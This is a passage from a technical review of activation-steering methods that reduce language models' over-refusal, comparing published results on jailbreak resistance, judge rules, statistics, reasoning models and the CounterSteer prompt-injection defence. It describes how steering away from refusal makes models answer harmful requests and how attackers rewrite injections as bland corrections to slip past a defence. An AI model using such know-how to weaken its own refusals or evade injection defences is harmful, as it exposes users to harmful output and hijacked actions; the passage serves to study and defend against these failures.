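Ablation has no α to tune, but λ similarly controls how much it weakens refusal. A lower λ leaves more of the true-refusal direction in w′, so ablating w′ weakens refusal more. In this invented example, v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompt starts at (5, 2) and the wrongly refused harmless prompt at (1, 4). The last two columns give their positions along v after ablation.

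| λ | w′ before rescaling | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.8) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0.8) | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | −1.3 |

As the steering coefficient λ falls, the model becomes less likely to refuse either a harmless prompt or a harmful one. There may be an intermediate value at which it answers the harmless prompt but still refuses the harmful one.

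Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. At λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refuses. At 0.8, it starts helpfully but warns that beheading can harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gives full instructions. They recommend values between 0.8 and 1 for most of the models they tested. Llama 2 13B can use a lower λ, because it then answers more harmless prompts but still rarely answers harmful ones.

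The next table gives the percentage of prompts answered before and after ablation.

| | Plain harmful requests | OR-Bench | XSTest, hardest questions | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 |
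| Llama 2 70B | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 |

The gains were largest on OR-Bench, which also supplied the training prompts, and small or absent on OKTest. MMLU scores fell by less than 1 point in every model. The two published XSTest results for Llama 2 7B, 57.6% and 42.4%, sum to 100%, so one of them may be the share of questions refused.

The harmful requests in this table come from JailbreakBench, but Wang and colleagues used them without any jailbreak. The results therefore show that the model still recognises undisguised harmful requests, but not whether it can still resist jailbreaks.

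### One vector may not cover every false refusal

False refusals may also vary too much for a single vector to correct. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks, such as translating or judging the sentiment of a sentence that sounds dangerous. The direction from answering to refusing differed between tasks. Wrongly refused prompts lay close to answered prompts for the same task, not in a separate region of refusals.

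Averaged over the tasks, the over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the true-refusal direction at layer 17. Ablating the true-refusal direction cut correct refusals from 68% to 20% and reduced false refusals by less. Steering with a separate vector for each task eliminated the false refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

*SafeConstellations* (2025) stores the typical activations of answered and refused prompts for each known task. It steers only if a new prompt matches one of those tasks and its activations resemble those of refused prompts, and it steers at no more than five layers. It therefore does not reduce over-refusal on tasks that the developer hasn't stored.

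### Testing against jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether models steered to reduce over-refusal could still resist attacks. They distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which steering leaves other behaviour alone:

- General specificity covers unrelated abilities, which they measured with MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of the text.
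- Control specificity covers a closely related behaviour that should stay the same, in this case refusal of plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity covers that same behaviour under attack. They measured it by putting 25 jailbreak texts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts.

They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector at one layer. The first uses a difference of means as the vector, and the second uses the weights of a linear probe. The third trains the vector to make the desired answers more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines that training with a probe. The fifth method is Wang and colleagues' ablation.

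For the methods that add a vector, Goyal and Daumé chose the α that gave the highest value of:

(share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts answered) − (share of plain harmful prompts answered)

They used 100 validation examples and tried strengths from 0.5 to 4, although their list of chosen values includes a 5. They also added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that the vectors would preserve correct refusals.

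The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful. A response counts as safe if Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, doesn't flag it.

| | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (level) | 84 | 43 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of means | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
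| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | +4 | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| Ablation | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |

Steering largely preserved refusal of plain harmful requests, and only the linear probe caused a statistically significant loss. Every method weakened resistance to jailbreaks, where the share of safe responses fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, a drop of 19 to 30 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting level.

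The share of safe responses to jailbreaks fell less in the other models, by 5 to 18 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, 8 to 15 in Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, except that the trained vector cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

On Llama 8B, the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to lose the most resistance to jailbreaks. Across the five methods, the correlation between the gain in compliance on PHTest and the loss of resistance is about 0.9. The pattern doesn't hold across models, since most methods raised Llama 3B's compliance on PHTest by 28 to 32 points with a much smaller loss of resistance.

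Including plain harmful requests in the training data gave little protection. The four added vectors reduced Llama 8B's safety on jailbreaks by 27 to 32 points without these requests and by 19 to 30 points with them. Only the trained vector improved much, but it then also made the model answer fewer OR-Bench questions than before.

### How a tuned strength can look safe

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests in the two directions in which Qwen's activations varied most at layer 20. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer prompts in that region will therefore affect both.

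The effect of steering also depends on how likely the model is to refuse before steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of refusal start at 6 for plain harmful requests, 1 for jailbreaks and 0.5 for harmless prompts that the model often refuses, and that each unit of steering lowers all three by 1.

| Push towards answering | Harmless prompts answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Difference between the two | Jailbreaks answered |
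|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.2% | 38 | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.7% | 62 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 1.8% | 80 | 73% |
| 3 | 92% | 4.7% | 88 | 88% |
| 4 | 97% | 11.9% | 85 | 95% |

Goyal and Daumé's rule would choose a push of 3. This setting would look safe because the model would still refuse 95% of plain harmful requests, but it would answer 88% of jailbreaks instead of 27%. Plain harmful requests start so far on the refusing side that a push strong enough to overturn most refusals of jailbreaks has little effect on them.

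A developer should therefore include jailbreaks when choosing the strength, and keep other kinds of attack for the final test. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known attacks may not protect against new ones. Tuning can also show that no strength is good enough. If jailbreaks replaced plain harmful requests in the example's rule, a push of 1 would be the best of the five, with a difference of 12 points, compared with 11 without steering. The vector moves both kinds of prompt equally and they start close together, so only a different vector could separate them.

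### Vectors for other purposes also weaken refusal

Steering can weaken refusal even when the vector was built for another purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested vectors for various traits and opinions, built from pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer to a multiple-choice question. The vectors were added to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

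A vector's subject predicted its effect on safety poorly, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In the five models larger than 3 billion parameters, the correlation between that similarity and the change in attack success per unit of α was between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the templates. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

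Even a steering vector for formatting can make a model answer more harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the share of plain harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0% to 11.5%. The steering strength depended on the activation's position, so varying α from prompt to prompt doesn't by itself prevent this problem.

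Xiong and colleagues also built a compliance vector from harmless instructions alone, by reversing the kind of refusal vector that Lee and colleagues use. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised harmful answers to harmful requests without jailbreaks from 2% to 38.5%. Most of Goyal and Daumé's results on such requests were far better, probably because their rule for choosing α penalised harmful answers. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector limited the increase in harmful answers, both with and without jailbreaks.

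The damage often grows with steering strength. Li and Kasneci (2026) measured the damage from vectors representing three behaviours unrelated to refusal in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. The table shows the average rise in attack success, in percentage points, for plain harmful requests and then for AutoDAN attacks.

| α | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 / 7.6 | 0.6 / 16.2 | 2.0 / 19.6 |
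| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.6 / 10.2 | 1.4 / 36.7 | 5.2 / 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 14.3 | 24.4 / 29.9 |

At α = 1, the success rate of AutoDAN attacks on the larger Qwen model rose by 37 points, but a test on plain requests would have shown almost no problem.

### Is the direction or the strength to blame?

Xiong and colleagues suggest a simple model in which refusal depends on a score, w · h, like the scores in position-based methods. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes this score by α × (w · v), so both direction and strength matter. A vector at right angles to w would be harmless at any strength, and any other vector becomes harmless as α approaches zero.

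The best evidence on direction comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues subtracted the part of the vector along the refusal direction. In the models above 3 billion parameters, this shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. One reason may be that a vector at right angles to one refusal direction can still overlap with another. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) found that one direction is enough to control refusals on safety grounds, but that several distinct directions work about equally well.

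Li and Kasneci instead used training to find a direction to remove. The training encourages refusal of harmful prompts, including three kinds of jailbreak, while limiting false refusals and changes to the vector's intended effect. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the gated method of the same name. The figures below are average attack success rates, in percent, with α = 1 for the steered models.

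| | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average, and the protection extended to attacks that were not in the training data. Most of the damage at this strength therefore comes from the vector's direction. The general formula rescales the corrected vector to its original length, but the simplified formula used in the main experiments does not, so the corrected vectors there may be shorter. Still, a vector that was only weaker would probably have lost more of its intended effect. Both Qwen models were also safer with the corrected vectors than without steering, so the vectors strengthened refusal.

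The Llama results don't fit the simple model. If the score changes by α × (w · v), reversing the sign of α should reverse the effect, as it mostly did in the Qwen models. But in Llama, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success by 29.9 points at α = 1.5 and by 23.6 points at α = −1.5. Strong steering in either direction may itself disrupt refusal in Llama.

These experiments used vectors built for purposes unrelated to refusal, so the harmful part could be separated from the useful part. Separating them may be harder when the vector is meant to reduce refusals. Goyal and Daumé report only one strength for each method and model, so their results can't distinguish between the two causes.

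A better test would compare vectors at the strengths that reduce refusals of harmless prompts by the same amount. If one vector then loses 5 points of jailbreak resistance and another loses 25, the first has the better direction. If all of them lose about the same amount, the loss comes with the benefit, and lowering α can only recover resistance by allowing more refusals of harmless prompts. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much damage comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

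The existing results for Llama 8B allow a rough version of this comparison, but the result depends on which harmless prompts are used. On PHTest, difference of means, the linear probe and ablation all gained 8 to 10 points, and they lost 25 to 30 points on jailbreaks, so the choice of direction seems to make little difference. On OR-Bench, difference of means gained 15 points, the linear probe 32 and ablation 57, so ablation looks much the best. The comparison therefore needs harmless prompts that represent what users ask.

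## How far the comparisons can be trusted

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer each outperform older steering methods in the papers that introduced them, but neither paper tests one against the other. An indirect comparison is difficult because the papers report very different results for the same older methods, even though they share three authors, three models, GPT-4o as the judge and six of seven attack types. Both also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

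The table lists average defence success rates in percent, first from Zhao and colleagues and then from Sheng and colleagues. In both papers, "Surgical" refers to Wang and colleagues' method of removing a false-refusal vector.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.14 / 48.00 | 41.43 / 20.57 | 30.29 / 24.69 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.57 / 76.94 | 69.57 / 47.09 | 41.57 / 43.94 |
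| Surgical | 75.71 / 82.83 | 40.00 / 80.31 | 79.00 / 42.06 |
| CAST | 63.43 / 80.57 | 42.00 / 67.31 | 34.14 / 72.97 |

On Qwen, Jailbreak Antidote is the best of the three methods in the first paper and the worst in the second, while Surgical goes from worst to best. On Gemma, Surgical does better in the first paper and CAST does better in the second, each by about 30 points or more.

Some of these averages don't match the results for individual attacks. The first paper's results for Llama without steering average 44.57%. In the second paper, the correct averages appear to be 49.43% for Llama without steering, 83.14% for CAST on Llama and 34.29% for Surgical on Gemma. The reported average for Jailbreak Antidote on Gemma, 43.94%, doesn't match either. The individual results would average 44.0% if the GCG result were 100% instead of 1%, so the collapse against GCG described earlier may be a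 misprint. These corrections don't explain the disagreement, and the one for Surgical on Gemma widens the gap to 45 points.

### What chance can explain

The standard error of a refusal rate p measured on n prompts is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 prompts and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% margin is about ±10 points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is about ±14 points. An average over seven attacks uses 700 prompts, which would reduce the margin for a difference to about ±5 points if the results were independent. They may not be, because each attack can disguise the same 100 requests. But even if the 700 prompts were no more informative than 100, the margin would be ±14 points, and a gap of 40 points is almost three times that.

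The GCG results may be less precise than they seem. Zhao and colleagues state that they used 100 requests, but all 24 GCG percentages in their main table are even numbers. That would be very unlikely with 100 requests and is what 50 would produce.

Results can also vary between repeated runs. In *CounterSteer*, a study of steering against instructions hidden in documents, Russinovich (2026) ran the same 180 test cases several times without a defence. Attack success ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, even with greedy decoding.

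Chance matters more when results are close. A model that refuses all 100 test prompts could still fail on up to about 3.6% of similar ones. Suppose one method refuses 90 of 100 prompts and another refuses 85 of the same 100. If they disagree on five prompts, all in favour of the first method, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If they disagree on 25 prompts, with 15 in favour of the first method and 10 in favour of the second, it would arise by chance about 42% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the published percentages alone.

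### The attacks were not the same

The results differ even without steering, so the tuning of the steering methods can't fully explain the differences. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused without steering, in the same order as before.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 57 / 92 | 92 / 25 | 6 / 0 |
| AutoDAN | 30 / 48 | 47 / 2 | 31 / 5 |
| Cipher | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
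| GCG | 60 / 58 | 88 / 22 | 90 / 75 |
| Encodings such as Base64 | 61 / 75 | 46 / 71 | 57 / 68 |
| ReNeLLM | 37 / 28 | 3 / 4 | 27 / 8 |

Refusal rates under AIM differ widely between the two papers, although AIM should be the easiest attack to reproduce because it is a fixed text with a space for the request. The rate in the second paper is 35 points higher for Llama and 67 points lower for Qwen. The papers link to different websites for AIM, so the wording may differ, and they may use different requests from AdvBench. Results for GCG and AutoDAN can vary more because these attacks search for new wording each time, and the outcome depends on the target model and the length of the search.

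The seventh attack also differs. Zhao and colleagues translate requests into languages that models have had little training in, while Sheng and colleagues use PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt against the target model. Replacing one attack in seven can change the average by at most 14.3 points. Without the seventh attack, the gap for CAST on Qwen shrinks from 25 points to 14.5, but the gap for CAST on Gemma is still 40 points, and the gaps for Surgical are 34.5 points on Qwen and 42 on Gemma.

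The papers agree much better on XSTest, whose questions are the same for everyone. As noted earlier, the tables of Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about which results belong to XSTest and which to OKTest. Almost all the percentages in their detailed table fit the sizes of the two test sets only with the labels the other way round. With the labels corrected, XSTest compliance without steering is:

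| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 92.8 | 96.0 | 83.2 |
| Sheng and colleagues | 92.4 | 97.2 | 82.0 |

No pair differs by more than 1.2 points, so the two teams probably ran the models in much the same way. The differences on jailbreaks without steering are therefore more likely to come from the attack prompts or from how the judge scored the responses.

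### The judges followed different rules

Both papers use GPT-4o to judge responses to jailbreaks but give it different instructions. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the answer "explicitly rejects" the question. Sheng and colleagues make the judge choose between "reject" and "jailbreak", and tell it to choose "jailbreak" if the response contains harmful instructions, even alongside a refusal. Taken literally, these rules classify some responses differently:

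| Response | Rule in Zhao and colleagues | Rule in Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Defended | Defended |
| Refusal followed by harmful instructions | Probably defended | Attack succeeded |
| Gibberish | Attack succeeded | Unclear |
| Harmless answer to a different question | Attack succeeded | Unclear |

The last kind of response occurs in one example from Sheng and colleagues, where Llama with Jailbreak Antidote responds to a Base64 attack by solving a problem about arranging the letters of "mathematics". The response is harmless, but it isn't a refusal.

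Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They compared two automatic judges with human labels on 50 responses, apparently half of them refusals. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" detected only 36% of the refusals, but it never misclassified another response as a refusal. A version of Llama Guard correctly classified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other responses.

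A judge's errors change a measured refusal rate as follows:

measured rate = (share of refusals recognised) × (true rate) + (share of other responses mistaken for refusals) × (1 − true rate)

If a model actually refused 90% of prompts, the phrase search would give a refusal rate of 32% and Llama Guard would give 77%. The error in comparing the two steering papers is probably smaller, because both use GPT-4o rather than a phrase search. A stricter judge alone also can't explain the AIM results, where refusals rose for Llama and fell for Qwen.

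### The older methods ran at different settings

Zhao and colleagues tuned AdaSteer by grid search on each model. Among the older methods, they report trying several settings only for Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical, and only on Llama. Sheng and colleagues show how results change with steering strength for Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and the plain refusal vector, but not for CAST. In describing the older methods, neither paper gives the strengths or thresholds used for its main results.

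The settings seem to have differed, judging by the drawbacks of each method. The next table uses the recalculated average for Surgical on Gemma and the corrected XSTest labels.

| | Defence success rate | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Surgical | 40 / 80 | 96.8 / 72.0 | 47.9 / 27.8 |
| Qwen, CAST | 42 / 67 | 95.2 / 93.6 | 47.9 / 26.9 |
| Gemma, Surgical | 79 / 34 | 90.8 / 87.6 | 39.0 / 40.2 |
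| Gemma, CAST | 34 / 73 | 83.2 / 76.4 | 50.3 / 24.7 |

On Qwen, Surgical had almost no effect in the first paper. In the second, it blocked far more attacks but did much more damage. Stronger steering in the second paper would produce this difference, so both results could be correct for the same method at two strengths. On Gemma, however, the two papers report similar damage but defence success rates that differ by 45 points. A difference in strength alone is unlikely to explain that.

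The teams may also have implemented Surgical differently from Wang and colleagues, who remove a direction to reduce false refusals. Sheng and colleagues describe Surgical as adding a vector, and in their tests it lowered Qwen's compliance with harmless questions by 25 points. Those results may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

The threshold is a likely cause of CAST's poor results. In the first paper, CAST barely changed Qwen's or Gemma's average defence success rate, possibly because its gate seldom opened or its vector was too weak. It also reduced Qwen's refusals of AIM attacks from 92% to 80% and of GCG attacks from 88% to 68%, although it is meant to increase them.

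In the second paper, the gate opened far too often. CAST scored 0.0% on GSM8K and MATH for all three models. Decoding was greedy, so the gate must have opened on at least the GSM8K problems the models solved without steering, which were 81 of 100 for Llama, 96 for Qwen and 79 for Gemma. Sheng and colleagues found that, for Llama, most mathematics problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers steering.

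This failure is not inevitable. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CAST also did badly on mathematics with Gemma 3 4B but barely affected Phi-4-mini. A developer who included mathematics among the harmless examples when setting the threshold would probably have noticed the problem.

For these reasons, AlphaSteer's defence success rate of 97% on Qwen doesn't show that it is better than AdaSteer, which reached 92% in the other paper. A 5-point difference is weak evidence when results for the same older method differ by 40 points.

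### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of adaptive and fixed strength would allow every method the same number of settings, the same jailbreaks and harmless prompts for tuning, and the same amount of adjustment by hand. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each result has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best result will be about 9 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the settings share test prompts, but a method tested at only one setting doesn't benefit from it.

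Testing the chosen settings once on new prompts removes this bias. Russinovich tested a candidate defence that outperformed the existing one in every comparison during development but did worse than it in the final test.

Comparisons should cover a range of strengths, because results at a single setting can't show whether a method is better or just applied more strongly. If one method blocks 60% of attacks with 2% false refusals and another blocks 90% with 8%, either could be better. Raising the strength of the first until it also causes 8% false refusals would show which blocks more attacks at that rate. Coherence and performance on ordinary tasks need the same comparison.

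The final test should also use kinds of attack that no method was tuned on. With seven kinds, a team could tune on six, test on the seventh, and repeat until each kind had been tested. This matters most for gates and learned steering, which can detect features of their training attacks. A fixed α also needs this check, because a strength that stops familiar attacks may be too weak for new ones.

A comparison meant to isolate the benefit of varying α should use the same vector at the same layers for the adaptive and fixed versions. AdaSteer's published ablations remove or replace its vectors but never hold both strengths constant. Sheng and colleagues come closer, since AlphaSteer and their plain-vector baseline use the same refusal vector. When they varied the strength of each, only the plain vector increasingly hurt performance on harmless tasks as it blocked more attacks. This is better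 evidence for adaptive strength than a comparison with older methods at unknown settings.

A further check would be to shuffle the computed strengths, so that each prompt received the α meant for another. The average strength would stay the same, so any loss of performance would show how much matching the strength to the prompt contributes.

Random vectors of the same length are another useful control. In Russinovich's tests, two random vectors did more damage to harmless tasks than the fitted vector did. Much of the damage from steering at that strength therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.

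All methods also need the same judge and the same limit on response length. Russinovich warns that an automatic check of whether an attack achieved its goal can't distinguish a refusal from a harmful response cut short by the length limit. Ideally, the team running the comparison would not have developed any of the methods being tested.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest models in AdaSteer's tests have 14 billion parameters, and the largest in AlphaSteer's have 9 billion. Researchers have tried other kinds of steering on larger models, including activation capping on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but those results don't show whether a formula for α fitted to small models would work on larger ones.

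Reasoning models add a different complication, because the answer depends on the chain of thought as well as the steering. Yang and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a difference of means from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, then used it to steer the model away from refusal. They tested it on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

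| Steering | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

With the original chain of thought in place, steering reversed only 39% of refusals. A vector measured at the end of the chain of thought, instead of the end of the request, reversed a similar 43%. Removing the chain of thought raised the share to 70%, so that text evidently helped maintain the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, it answered 94% of the requests. The new chain of thought without steering led it to answer 48%.

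The steering figures come from the layers where steering worked best, so they may be slightly too high. But the 31-point difference between keeping the original chain of thought and removing it is much larger than sampling error would explain.

The 39% figure comes from an artificial setup in which steering begins only after the model has finished reasoning. If steering is active from the start, as in the fixed-strength methods, the vector also influences the chain of thought, so the 94% result is more relevant. The 39% figure does suggest a risk for defences that intervene late, because a push towards refusal may have to overcome reasoning in favour of answering that a jailbreak has already produced.

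That last point is an inference, because Yang and colleagues steered only away from refusal and tested no jailbreaks. They also used a single model and reported results for different layers, not for different values of α. Shah and colleagues did steer reasoning models towards refusal, with success on Qwen3-8B but poor results on GPT-OSS-20B.

Neither experiment measures whether an α that suits the chain of thought also suits the final answer, so a developer would need to check both. Steering could damage the reasoning while leaving the answer coherent, or produce a refusal after the chain of thought had already revealed the harmful information.

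### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the seven attacks on AdaSteer takes the steering into account. Sheng and colleagues optimised GCG prompts against AlphaSteer, but only for 200 steps on one model. Russinovich tested a steering defence, CounterSteer, against a much wider range of informed attackers. However, CounterSteer defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It doesn't make the model refuse harmful requests from users.

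CounterSteer subtracts a fixed vector from every token of the text that a tool returns, as the model reads it:

h ← ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The direction d has length 1 and represents treating text as an instruction to follow. The number σ is the standard deviation of the training activations along d, so α is measured in standard deviations. After subtracting ασd from the activation h, the formula rescales the result to h's original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (0, 1) and ασ = 4, the subtraction gives (3, 0), and rescaling gives (5, 0). The chosen α ranges from 5 to 12 across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, but Russinovich warns that these values aren't comparable between models.

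The defence has no detector to fool, but attackers can still look for text that works despite the push. These results are for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Attack | Success without CounterSteer | Success with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of injections | 47.5% | 7.9% |
| Injections rewritten against the defended agent, up to six rounds | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Best of 24 wordings that try to change a value in a legitimate action | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
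| GCG, with a vector that the attacker rebuilt | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GCG, with the exact vector and α | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

Knowing the exact vector helped the attacker very little, though the 95% interval for that result runs from 1% to 13%. Searching for better wording helped far more. It usually succeeded when the injection tried to change a value, such as a payment detail, in an action the user had requested. The most successful wordings were bland corrections, which the vector handles poorly because it comes mainly from injections that claim authority.

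A defence can withstand a gradient attack and still fail against an attack written in ordinary language. The rewritten injections gave similar results on Qwen3-30B, where CounterSteer reduced their success rate from 73.0% to 18.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the injections succeeded too rarely without a defence to show how much CounterSteer helps.

Another test targeted the steering strength. Because the vector has a fixed length, an attacker who could make the activations longer would reduce the vector's relative strength. When Russinovich artificially made the activations for the injected instructions 25% longer, which lowers relative strength by 20%, some of the attacks started working again. No actual text tested lengthened them by more than about 1%. The same test would be worthwhile for refusal steering, where a small reduction in relative strength could put a jailbreak back on the steep part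 of the curve.

The defence rates themselves don't apply to jailbreaks. CounterSteer can steer all tool results because they should rarely contain instructions for the model to follow. A jailbreak arrives in the user's message, which CounterSteer leaves alone, and pushing every user message towards refusal would bring back over-refusal. Russinovich also mentions that AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector in a pilot for this project. The pilot tested prompt injection, so it is weak evidence about refusal, but it is a reason not to assume that a learned strength will always beat a fixed one.

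The paper calls its final settings "deployed", meaning they were used in tests on open models with public benchmarks. Those tests don't show how the defence would perform in real use, where requests are more varied and attackers have more time.
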